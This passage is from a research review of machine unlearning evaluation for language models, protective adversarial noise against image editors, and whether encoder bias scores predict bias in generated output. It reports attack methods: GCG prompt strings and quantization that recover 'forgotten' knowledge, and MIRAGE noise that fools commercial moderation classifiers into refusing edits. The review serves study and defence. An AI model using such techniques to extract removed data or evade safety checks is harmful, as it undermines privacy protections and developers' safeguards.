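| NPO with a retain penalty | 0.0 | 49.2 | 23.3 | 36.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

SimNPO looks better than RMU at full precision but far worse at four bits, where it reproduces much of the books' text. GradDiff's score for recalling facts rises from 0 to 29.0, but this is less worrying than it looks because a model that had never seen the books scores 24.4.

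The failure doesn't appear everywhere. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) analysed about 400 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2 1B on TOFU. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general ability or had not clearly forgotten the target data. Four-bit precision caused no general jump in word overlap with the forgotten answers, although the probability models assigned to those answers was less stable. A developer who tested only a small model on TOFU could easily miss the problem that appeared on MUSE.

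The evidence on reworded questions is also mixed. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing could raise an unlearned model's score tenfold. But when Di Gennaro and colleagues tested two methods on the Qwen2.5 family with TOFU, rewording the questions didn't recover the answers. At around 1 billion parameters, the fitted scores were 0.31 to 0.34 for reworded questions and 0.38 to 0.39 for the original ones.

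### When a test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues object that many of these tests don't show whether a model still had the knowledge or picked it up during the test. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some TOFU authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered, so the questions must contain patterns that help a model guess. An unlearned model could improve in the same way, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it had never forgotten.

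Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had used an attack called Enhanced GCG to find a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues compare the information in that many correct answers with the most that the string could hold:

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

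In principle, then, the string is long enough to hold the answers, but it may not have contained them. The attack computed it using fewer than ten questions, so any information about the other questions would have had to come from the models involved in the computation.

Feng and colleagues show that a higher score after an attack that adds a string to the prompt doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2 1B on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that copy and seven questions to compute a string. Putting the string in front of the test questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The experiment is somewhat artificial, since the copy had seen the whole test.

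The answer format can also change the conclusion. Researchers can score a multiple-choice question by the model's most likely letter or by the average log-probability of each full answer. Feng and colleagues found that further training restored unlearned models' accuracy when they scored letters, but much less when they scored full answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Enhanced GCG reached 53.9% with letters and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

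In another test, the researchers searched for the shortest added string that would make a model give the right answer. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, unlearning with either RMU or NPO slightly reduced the success rate. When it had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate on two of the three subjects, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. The same model can therefore appear to have lost knowledge in one format but not in another, so a single test can overstate or understate how well unlearning worked.

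Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearning. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, and they suggest limiting how much an attacker may add. Downstream task awareness means that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including writing free text as well as answering multiple-choice questions. They also recommend memorisation tests. If a short prompt makes the model recite a long passage it was supposed to forget, unlearning has failed, but a negative result doesn't show that it succeeded.

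These objections don't explain away all the failures above. Lowering the precision gives the model no new information, so teaching can't explain the return of text from 0 to 71.3. Yoon, Hong and colleagues' control also rules out teaching in their experiment, since the same training recovered no names from a model that had never seen them. The five examples that restored Zephyr's biology score are harder to interpret without a similar control. They could hardly have taught the model much biology, but they might have helped it choose answer letters again.

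### Training seeds and fine-tuned memories

Most studies train one model and run each unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show why this can mislead. A training seed sets the random choices made in training the original model, and an unlearning seed sets those made while unlearning. With I training seeds and J unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average result is

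$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Repeating unlearning on the same trained model reduces only the variance that comes from unlearning. For UNSIR, a method for image classifiers, the average variance in accuracy on a forgotten class was 38.6 from training and 22.9 from unlearning. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model would leave a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten trained models would reduce it to 2.5.

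Those numbers come from an experiment with 75 training seeds, but the evidence for language models is much more limited. Lanyon and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 1B on TOFU with five seeds and tried to make it forget 1% of the data. With some methods, including gradient ascent, results from individual seeds covered nearly the full possible range. Part of this spread probably comes from TOFU's forgetting score, which is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference from a retrained model. Even if unlearning worked perfectly every time, p-values would be scattered between 0 and 1. But the models' general ability score, which isn't a p-value, also varied from seed to seed. Training one more model took only about ten minutes, so using a single seed at this size is hard to justify.

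Fine-tuning is a more basic problem, because running more seeds can't correct for it. König and colleagues point out that researchers often fine-tune a model on the same examples many times, whereas in pretraining a model may see each example once. Repetition strengthens memorisation, and models tend to quickly forget examples seen early in pretraining. Studies based on fine-tuning therefore tend to overstate how much a model memorises and how easily an attacker can extract the memorised data. A developer who relies on these studies may give up useful abilities to solve a privacy problem that is smaller than they suggest.

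Pretraining knowledge is not necessarily easier to remove. A model may barely retain a private address that appeared once in its training data, even before unlearning, but a widely discussed fact will have appeared many times in many forms. A method tuned on 20 questions about an invented author could be stronger than necessary for the address and too weak for the fact.

### Whether the ranking of methods holds

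Researchers could still use small experiments to choose a method if the best one stayed the best on other models. *OpenUnlearning* makes such comparisons easier by providing common code for nine methods and three benchmarks, with TOFU models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its main comparison ranks eight methods on TOFU overall, rather than separately for each model size. The table shows four of these methods. The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell from a model whether the forgotten examples were in its training data. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so one very low score makes the combined score low.

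| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | General ability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff ranks last of the eight methods but would rank second with an ordinary average, so the ranking depends heavily on the formula. Dorna and colleagues warn about this and also found that how researchers choose each method's settings can change the order.

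The forgetting measures are imperfect too. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the knowledge to be forgotten and 30 without it, then tested how well each measure separated the two groups. Word overlap scored 0.79, meaning it correctly ranked a random pair of models, one from each group, 79% of the time. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest, scored 0.92.

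In *OpenUnlearning*, RMU makes models forget more than SimNPO does, but when Di Gennaro and colleagues tested it on Llama-2 7B, the model barely forgot the TOFU authors. The difference may come from tuning, since Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each method, while Di Gennaro and colleagues used recommended ones.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also ran MASC and SimNPO on four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Forgetting scores stayed in roughly the same range at every size, while general ability rose with model size. In the fitted curves, it rises from about 0.42 for the smallest model to 0.62 for the largest after SimNPO, and from about 0.40 to 0.60 after MASC. Within this family, the two methods compared in much the same way on the smaller models as on the larger ones.

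The comparison came out differently on Llama-2 7B, where MASC had a large advantage. Word overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.37 for MASC and 0.65 for SimNPO. At 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, the fitted scores are about 0.41 and 0.38, slightly in SimNPO's favour. The order for general ability also reverses. The settings may have differed along with the models, but anyone choosing a method from the Llama result would have expected MASC to have a clear advantage on Qwen, and it didn't.

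Constant forgetting scores also don't prove that unlearning works equally well at every size. Before any training on TOFU, the smallest Qwen model had a word overlap of 0.20 with the answers and the largest had 0.43, just from producing plausible text. A score of 0.38 could therefore mean incomplete forgetting in the small model and complete forgetting in the large one. Fine-tuning also raises the overlap by teaching the style of the answers, so only a comparison with a retrained model of each size would show how complete the forgetting is.

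*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of benchmark to models that accept images and tests eight models from four families. It finds trade-offs between forgetting, general ability and resistance to attack. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model.

### Filtering the data before training

The retrained models show, on a small scale, that leaving data out from the start can prevent its recovery. Lower precision hardly changed how much of the Harry Potter text the retrained model reproduced, and further training restored no TOFU names in a model that had never seen them. A filtered model has no hidden copy of the data to recover, so this robustness doesn't depend on the choice of unlearning method.

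But these models had gaps only in their fine-tuning data. A developer who filters pretraining data has to find the unwanted material in a far larger and messier collection. The model may also infer some of the removed material from the remaining text. If it can, an unlearned model that matches a retrained one would satisfy Yoon, Jun and No's definition of unlearning and still have a dangerous ability.

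Filtering also has to happen before training. That may suit a developer who already knows a model shouldn't learn certain virology, but it doesn't help someone who asks a year later to have their data removed. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes a compromise called SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data so that a deletion request requires retraining only the affected models. The paper considers SISA rarely practical for large language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage.

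## Protective image noise against newer generators

Although photographers can't control which pictures AI developers train on, they can alter their own before posting them. PhotoGuard, Glaze and Mist add faint noise to a picture to stop image generators from editing it or copying its style. The noise is an adversarial perturbation, like those that make a chatbot misdescribe a photo, but the picture's owner adds it as a defence.

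### How the tools compute the noise

Stable Diffusion edits a picture by first compressing it with an encoder into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, which the generator then changes to suit the prompt. Unlike CLIP's encoder, this one only has to keep enough information for the decoder to restore the picture.

The simpler version of PhotoGuard attacks this encoder, E. In the form that Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, give, it looks for a picture x̂ that stays close to the original x but has the latent of something else, such as a plain grey picture:

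$$\min_{\hat x}\ \lVert E(\hat x) - z_{\text{grey}} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat x - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

If this works, the generator starts from something like a grey rectangle, and the person in the photo doesn't appear in the edit.

*Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the other tools. Mist attacks the encoder and the generator's denoising steps together. Glaze is for artists who fear someone will fine-tune a generator on their work. It makes a copy of the artwork in an unrelated style, then pushes the original's latent towards the copy's. Nightshade pushes a picture's latent towards an unrelated subject, so that a model trained on such pictures learns the wrong association.

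All of these tools need a public encoder or generator to compute the noise. If the copier uses the same model, the encoder is shared. Otherwise the noise has to work on a model the toolmaker has never seen and that may not exist yet.

### Edits that still follow the prompt

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) tested three protection tools on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They edited each picture with and without the noise and used two automatic scores to measure how well the result matched the prompt. For each ordinary photo, they wrote one prompt close to the original caption and one far from it, such as "Two cats lounging on a couch" for a photo of a girl entering a wooden cabin. The table shows how often the edit matched the prompt at least as well with the noise as without it.

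| Tool and edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, far prompt | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, new style for a photo | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, new style for a painting | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, new style for a painting | 54% | 57% |

These figures are not edit success rates. They would be about 50% if the noise changed the scores only at random, so Mist and Glaze apparently did little to stop edits from following the prompt. With PhotoGuard, edits often matched the prompt better. Tang and colleagues suggest that the generator replaces noisy areas with new content drawn from the prompt, and they conclude that the noise can help someone copying the image.

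That conclusion seems too strong for the far prompts. The researchers' own definition of a successful misuse requires the edit to keep some of the original photo, but these two scores measure only how well the edit matches the prompt. A generator that had completely lost the photo of the girl could still draw two excellent cats and score well, even though the result would not misuse her photo.

The test is also a little unfair to Glaze, which was designed to protect against fine-tuning rather than direct edits. Other Glaze results need care too. *StyleGuard* (2025) tested its own reimplementation because it had no access to a shared codebase from Glaze's developers.

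### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Flux

Kim and colleagues noticed that protective noise consists largely of very fine detail, which ordinary image processing tends to remove. Their tool, BlurGuard, divides a picture into regions and blurs the noise by a different amount in each, so that the result has a more natural mix of coarse and fine detail.

Researchers computed protective noise on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 80 pictures, at a budget of 16/255, and tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They also computed noise directly on each newer model to measure how much protection is lost in transfer. The scores below are FIDs, which measure how much the edits of protected pictures differ from the edits of the originals. A higher FID means more disruption. The scores assume that a copier tries seven ways of removing the noise and keeps the most effective one for each picture.

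| Tool | SD 3.5, noise from SD 1.4 | SD 3.5, direct noise | FLUX.1, noise from SD 1.4 | FLUX.1, direct noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 112.6 | 121.6 | 72.6 | 80.2 |
| Mist | 120.2 | 118.9 | 63.6 | 84.1 |
| BlurGuard | 117.7 | 125.3 | 74.3 | 85.2 |

BlurGuard's transferred noise has 94% of the effect of direct noise on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 87% on FLUX.1. Mist's noise loses none of its effect when transferred to the first model and about a quarter when transferred to the second. These results suggest good transfer, but the scale has no clear zero, because removing noise slightly changes even an unprotected picture, which changes the edit. Without a score for unprotected pictures that went through the same treatment, it's hard to know how much of a score of 74 comes from the protection.

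BlurGuard protects images better than PhotoGuard against a copier who removes the noise, but its headline percentages make the advantage look much larger than it is. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, BlurGuard kept 93% of its effect after noise removal, compared with 46% for PhotoGuard. But PhotoGuard started with a much larger effect (202, compared with 116), so the final scores were 108 for BlurGuard and 92 for PhotoGuard.

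A bigger problem is that an edit of a protected photo can look very different from an edit of the unprotected one and still give the copier what they wanted. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BODYBENCH* for one of the worst misuses, turning ordinary photos into fake nudes. They used 648 synthetic people and an editor based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that repaints a chosen region of a picture. Two standard measures of image difference, PSNR and SSIM, correlated only weakly with nudity in the output (−0.16 and −0.18). Kim and colleagues report both measures alongside FID.

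Protection can fail even when the generator stays the same. Of the four tools in *BODYBENCH*, only AdvPaint gave strong protection, and only when the owner had guessed exactly which region the copier would repaint. It then scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no nudity or exposed skin. The score fell to 0.74 when the copier's region was slightly larger and to 0.28 when it was larger still. PhotoGuard scored 0.33 even with the exact region, worse than the 0.49 for unprotected photos.

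### Recomputing the noise for newer editors

A toolmaker can also use an old method to compute new noise for a new editor. Two teams did this with PhotoGuard and got very different results. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, tested it on the open editors FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit with a noise budget of 12/255. Edits succeeded on 80% to 82% of attempts without protection and 78% to 82% with it. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, found that PhotoGuard cut edit success on FLUX.2 from 81% to 12% at the same budget.

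The teams used different pictures, instructions and judges, but those differences probably don't account for a gap this large. PhotoGuard may suit FLUX.2's encoder better. On FIBO Edit, which both teams tested, the budget could explain much of the disagreement. Grebe and colleagues used a budget of 32/255 there, and success fell from 58% to 32%.

Both teams also designed new methods to suit how these editors work. Like the original Flux, the editors use attention to mix text and image vectors, but they also include vectors from the source picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues make the developing image attend so strongly to the source that the editor copies it instead of editing it. This cut average edit success from 81% to 24%. VETO spreads the attention between the two images so widely that the editor can't pick out the details it needs, which cut success on FLUX.2 to 3.3% at a budget of only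 4/255.

VETO's noise also transferred well within the FLUX.2 family. When Grebe and colleagues tested the same protected pictures on four other versions, including a smaller model, edits succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 67% to 77% without protection. To protect against edits by FIBO Edit as well, they computed one noise pattern on both editors together, which a picture's owner can do only for editors whose weights are public.

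### Tests on commercial editors

In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grade how well researchers have tested such tools. White-box evidence comes from tests on the model used to compute the noise, grey-box evidence from tests on a model that shares known components with it, and black-box evidence from tests on an unrelated model. Of the 34 methods in their table for protecting pictures from existing generators, 9 have white-box evidence, 17 grey-box and 8 black-box. PhotoGuard is in the white-box group and BlurGuard in the black-box group. The grades don't measure how well the protection worked.

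Only two of the 34 methods had been tried on commercial generation services, and none had evidence from sustained use.

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has since tested image editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Earlier protections, including PhotoGuard, had very low success rates on all three. MIRAGE succeeded more than 88% of the time because it attacks a different part of the product, the check that commercial services run on an uploaded picture against their content rules before editing it. It uses several CLIP-style encoders and open moderation models to make an innocent photo resemble forbidden content, such as gore, so the service refuses to edit it.

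This fits the earlier finding that images made on independent encoders can mislead commercial models about what a picture shows. The moderation system already detects gore, so the noise only has to imitate it. Noise aimed at the generator's own encoder has no such existing category to imitate. But MIRAGE does nothing against someone who runs an open editor without moderation, and a company whose service refuses ordinary holiday photos has a strong incentive to fix the problem.

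### Why the worst case matters

The owner of a published picture has to commit to one noise pattern, and can't update the copies that other people have saved. The copier can wait for a better editor, process the picture first, and look at each result before trying again. Let F be the editors available to the copier and G the ways of processing the picture beforehand. If b is 1 when an edit fails and 0 when it succeeds, the picture's protection is

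$$\text{protection}(\hat x) = \min_{f \in F,\ g \in G}\ b\big(f(g(\hat x))\big)$$

A picture is safe only if the tool blocks every editor, so the tool's average success rate across editors doesn't determine how many pictures are safe. Suppose a tool blocks each of five editors on 80% of pictures, for an average of 80%. If all five editors get through on the same pictures, 80% of pictures are safe. If the failures are independent, 0.8⁵, or 33%, are safe. If each editor gets through on a different fifth of the pictures, none are safe.

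An average still helps predict what happens with a casual copier, who tries one popular app and gives up. It is little help in predicting what happens with a determined copier, and harassment and fraud can attract determined people.

Simple image processing can weaken most of this noise. Grebe and colleagues trained a version of VETO to withstand such processing, but compression and resizing like that on social media sites still brought edit success back to 55% of the unprotected rate. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary generators to weaken six kinds of protection and warned of "a false sense of security".

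The toolmakers accept much of this criticism. According to Peng and colleagues, PhotoGuard's developers themselves showed that its noise was fragile, and their work points to a need for policy measures as well. Kim and colleagues say that noise can make AI editing harder but doesn't stop people from editing a picture by hand, and that it no longer protects a picture once an unprotected copy is public. Abdel Magid and colleagues reply that protection still has value despite these weaknesses, provided that its makers state which editor and kind of edit they tested.

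Future systems can also defeat old noise by accident. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an image generator's encoder with extra training to resist perturbations. With that encoder, the generator produced good edits of pictures containing PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze noise. If a developer adopted such an encoder for reliability, every picture that relied on the old encoder's weakness would lose its protection.

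Adding an editor to F cannot raise the minimum, so today's worst case is an upper limit on future protection. Even today's worst case is hard to calculate from published results, which usually give a separate rate for each editor. Against VETO, the five versions of FLUX.2 succeeded on 3.3%, 6.0%, 4.3%, 1.3% and 4.3% of the test edits. A copier who tried each version once would succeed on at least 6% of the edits and possibly as many as 19%, depending on how often the versions succeed on the same edits.

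## Bias measured in an encoder and bias in the system's output

To measure gender bias in an image generator, researchers have to generate many pictures and classify the people in them. Measuring bias in the generator's text encoder takes only a few word lists and some arithmetic. Many researchers therefore use an encoder score as a surrogate for bias in the finished system, which works only if the two change together.

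### Embedding association tests

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word, sentence or picture. Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017, modelled on a psychological test of people's automatic associations. It compares two groups of items, X and Y, by how close their embeddings are to two sets of attributes, A and B. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, give the formula for an item w as

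$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

and the score for the whole test, called the effect size, as

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

Suppose X is two stereotypically male jobs, Y is two stereotypically female ones, and each attribute set has a single word:

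| | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| carpenter | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| librarian | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The averages are 0.15 and −0.15, so the gap is 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, which gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

If an edit shrank all four values of s to a tenth of their size, the gap would fall to 0.03, but the effect size d would still be 1.9. The effect size measures the gap relative to the spread of the values, so it can stay the same even when the gap changes a lot.

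### The test on word vectors

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT predicts bias in use. They trained word vectors with word2vec and fastText, then made the vectors more or less biased in two ways. One method removed some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text. The other moved the finished vectors, for example pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. After each change, they recomputed WEAT, trained a system on the vectors and measured the system's bias.

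Their two tasks were coreference resolution in English (working out whom a word like "she" refers to) and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. They measured bias as a gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases it finds).

Changes in WEAT did not reliably track changes in the systems' bias. Coreference with word2vec showed the clearest relationship, a moderate positive correlation, but fastText showed none on the same task. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers adjusted the trained vectors and negative when they changed the training text. The Spanish experiments showed no overall positive correlation for bias concerning either women or migrants, though they had fewer data points. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers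 should measure bias in the application itself.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measurements often concerned different biases. One of the WEAT lists compares maths with the arts, for example, but the coreference test, WinoBias, is about jobs. They took new word lists from the test data, so for WinoBias, WEAT compared stereotypically male jobs with stereotypically female ones. They then repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT scores and the systems' bias, across both algorithms and several performance measures.

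| Bias in the system | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the lists reversed the conclusion. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to choose which words to move when they changed the vectors' bias. With the original lists, they mostly moved words about subjects such as science and art, which may have had little effect on sentences about jobs. The result shows that WEAT can work well when the score, the edit and the application all concern the same words, but not how much of the improvement came from the score alone.

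Matching didn't make the score useful for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a detector depends on more than associations between words. Even for coreference, bias remained at a WEAT of 0. F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

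### Bias scores for CLIP

Ghate and colleagues applied 26 association tests to 131 CLIP models. Each test measured which of two groups was closer to pleasant words or pictures. The training dataset was the main predictor of the scores, while architecture and model size had no significant effect. One family of datasets had been filtered by a neural network to improve performance. Models trained on those datasets had effect sizes about 0.6 higher than models trained on CC12M, whose makers had removed some references to social groups.

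The paper also reports that intrinsic bias (bias measured in the embeddings) often correlates with downstream performance, measured as average results on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. This correlation is not evidence that intrinsic bias predicts downstream bias, because a model can do well on these tasks while making most of its mistakes on one group of people.

The strongest correlations, from 0.44 to 0.82, came from tests comparing flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, which aren't social biases. For race, only the picture-only test had a significant positive correlation, of 0.35. Two of the gender correlations were negative, meaning that better-performing models associated women less strongly with pleasantness relative to men.

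CLIP's bias score depends on whether the test uses text or images. On average, the CLIP models tested associated younger people with pleasantness in text-only tests, but older people in image-only tests. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder and LLaVA uses its image encoder, so an average of the two scores could be wrong about both systems.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the question by comparing intrinsic bias in CLIP and BLIP-2 with bias in the pictures and captions they retrieve. But retrieval ranks items by the same kind of similarity that the bias score measures, while an image generator does much more with the encoder's vectors.

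### Biased prompt vectors in image generators

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, prove a link between biased prompt vectors and biased pictures. Let b be the prompt "nurse", a + b the prompt "female nurse", and e the text encoder. Let p be the distribution of pictures that the generator produces from each prompt. Total variation (TV) measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The proof gives

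$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b,\, p_{a+b}) \le L\sqrt{T}\, \lVert e(b) - e(a+b) \rVert$$

where T is the length of the denoising process and L limits how strongly the denoiser can react to a change in the prompt vector. If "nurse" and "female nurse" have almost the same vector, the generator must draw almost the same pictures for both.

The bound is useful only when the vectors are extremely close, as Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge. In their measurements of CLIP, "nurse" had a similarity of 0.973 to "female nurse" and 0.951 to "male nurse". For vectors of length 1, those are distances of 0.23 and 0.31. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about "female nurse" once L√T is above about 4.3. The theorem also doesn't show that a prompt vector halfway between "female nurse" and "male nurse" would produce equal numbers of men and women.

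In their experiments, gender bias in CLIP's text vectors correlated mildly with the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures across 146 professions, which provides some further support. However, the researchers used a CLIP model to sort the pictures by gender. If that model tends to classify nurses as women, it could create some of the correlation, much as CLIP can misjudge an attack designed to fool it.

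Stable Diffusion's training pictures are also unbalanced, so the bias in its output may not come from the text encoder. To separate the two causes, Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small generator on 36,000 synthetic pictures, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. The generator used word vectors in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" was closer to "man". In its output, women made up 59.6% of the nurses, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of the pictures for "person".

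The results are in the predicted directions, but the evidence is weak. Only 109 of the 170 nurse pictures were clear enough to use, and 59.6% is about two standard errors from an even split. The result for philosophers could easily be due to chance.

Biased embeddings can also distort how researchers judge a generator. CLIPScore rates how well a picture fits a prompt by the similarity of their CLIP vectors. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photos of male and female doctors and nurses and compared all of them with both job titles:

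| Prompt | Average score, men | Average score, women |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 |

On these averages, a generator that drew only male doctors and female nurses would score about 2.5% higher than one that drew equal numbers of men and women in each job. A developer who used CLIPScore to choose between them could therefore favour the more stereotyped generator. Kuchlous and colleagues largely removed the problem by scoring each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score.

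### Debiasing the encoder and checking the output

The most direct test is to debias an encoder and then measure the generator's output. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for five methods in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*. Their own method, SPD, repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender from a vector and removes the directions that the classifier relies on.

In the table, retrieval skew measures how far the gender mix of the top 100 pictures for a neutral caption differs from the mix in the whole collection. Image skew is the average share of pictures that show the more common gender when the prompt names a job but no gender. The last column shows how often Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) generated the wrong gender when the prompt specified one. CoDi is another generator.

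| Method | Retrieval skew, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image skew, SDXL | Image skew, CoDi | Wrong gender, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 83.3% | 84.9% | 2.4% |
| Prompt-Debias | 0.150 | 82.8% | 81.6% | 42.5% |
| DeAR | 0.139 | 99.9% | 86.1% | 44.6% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.092 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 2.1% |
| SFID | 0.074 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 0.8% |
| SPD | 0.070 | 78.7% | 81.2% | 0.8% |

The methods other than DeAR rank in the same order on the retrieval test as in SDXL, though some of the differences are tiny. But the retrieval test greatly overstates the benefit. SPD cut retrieval skew by 59% but lowered image skew by less than five percentage points. With ten pictures per job, even a generator that chose genders at random would have an image skew of about 62%, so SPD removed roughly a fifth of SDXL's skew above that level. The comparison isn't exact, because SDXL doesn't use the CLIP model in the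 retrieval test, and SPD cut retrieval skew by only 21% to 38% with two other encoders.

An encoder's bias score can be a badly misleading guide to bias in the system's output. For example, DeAR reduced retrieval skew by 19%, but when it was used with SDXL, nearly all the generated images for each job showed one gender. When prompts specified a gender, SDXL got one gender wrong 89% of the time and the other almost never.

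Two measurements on the same encoder can also disagree about whether a debiasing method worked. After SFID, a simple classifier could still identify gender from CLIP's image vectors 94% of the time, almost as often as before, but retrieval skew had fallen by more than half.

Editing the text encoder can have a much larger effect on pictures. *LightFair* (2025) fine-tunes the encoder so that the vector for "doctor" is equally far from the average vectors of the generator's own pictures of male and female doctors. On a scale where 0 means an even split, this cut gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. Using the generator's own pictures may have helped. Bias fell less on more varied prompts from an existing dataset, from 0.61 to 0.48 in version 1.5.

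The best part of a model to debias may differ between CLIP and a generative vision-language model. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing CLIP's vision encoder eliminated its gender gap on one test, while debiasing its text encoder left a gap of 0.05. In PaliGemma 2, a generative model from Google, the text side was the main source of bias, and debiasing it reduced the gap to 0.01. The best part to debias can also differ between versions of CLIP. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) got better results by debiasing the text encoder in CLIP ViT-B/16 but the image encoder in a larger CLIP model.

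### Correlation across models and the effect of an edit

A bias score can predict which systems are more biased even if lowering the score doesn't make a system less biased. Suppose ten encoders are trained on ten datasets, and the more stereotyped datasets produce both higher WEAT scores and generators that draw more female nurses. The scores could correlate perfectly with the number of female nurses drawn. A developer then adjusts the vectors of the test words until one encoder's score is zero. If the generator gets the same association from elsewhere in the prompt's vectors, it will still draw as many female nurses as before.

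*LightFair* gives an example of an encoder measure that predicts output bias but is not enough to control it. Across 80 occupations in Stable Diffusion, jobs whose distances to male and female pictures differed more tended to have more gender bias in the output. But training the encoder only to equalise those distances brought limited improvement, which the paper attributes to overfitting. The large reductions above also required other training goals, including one that kept the text vectors close to the pictures.

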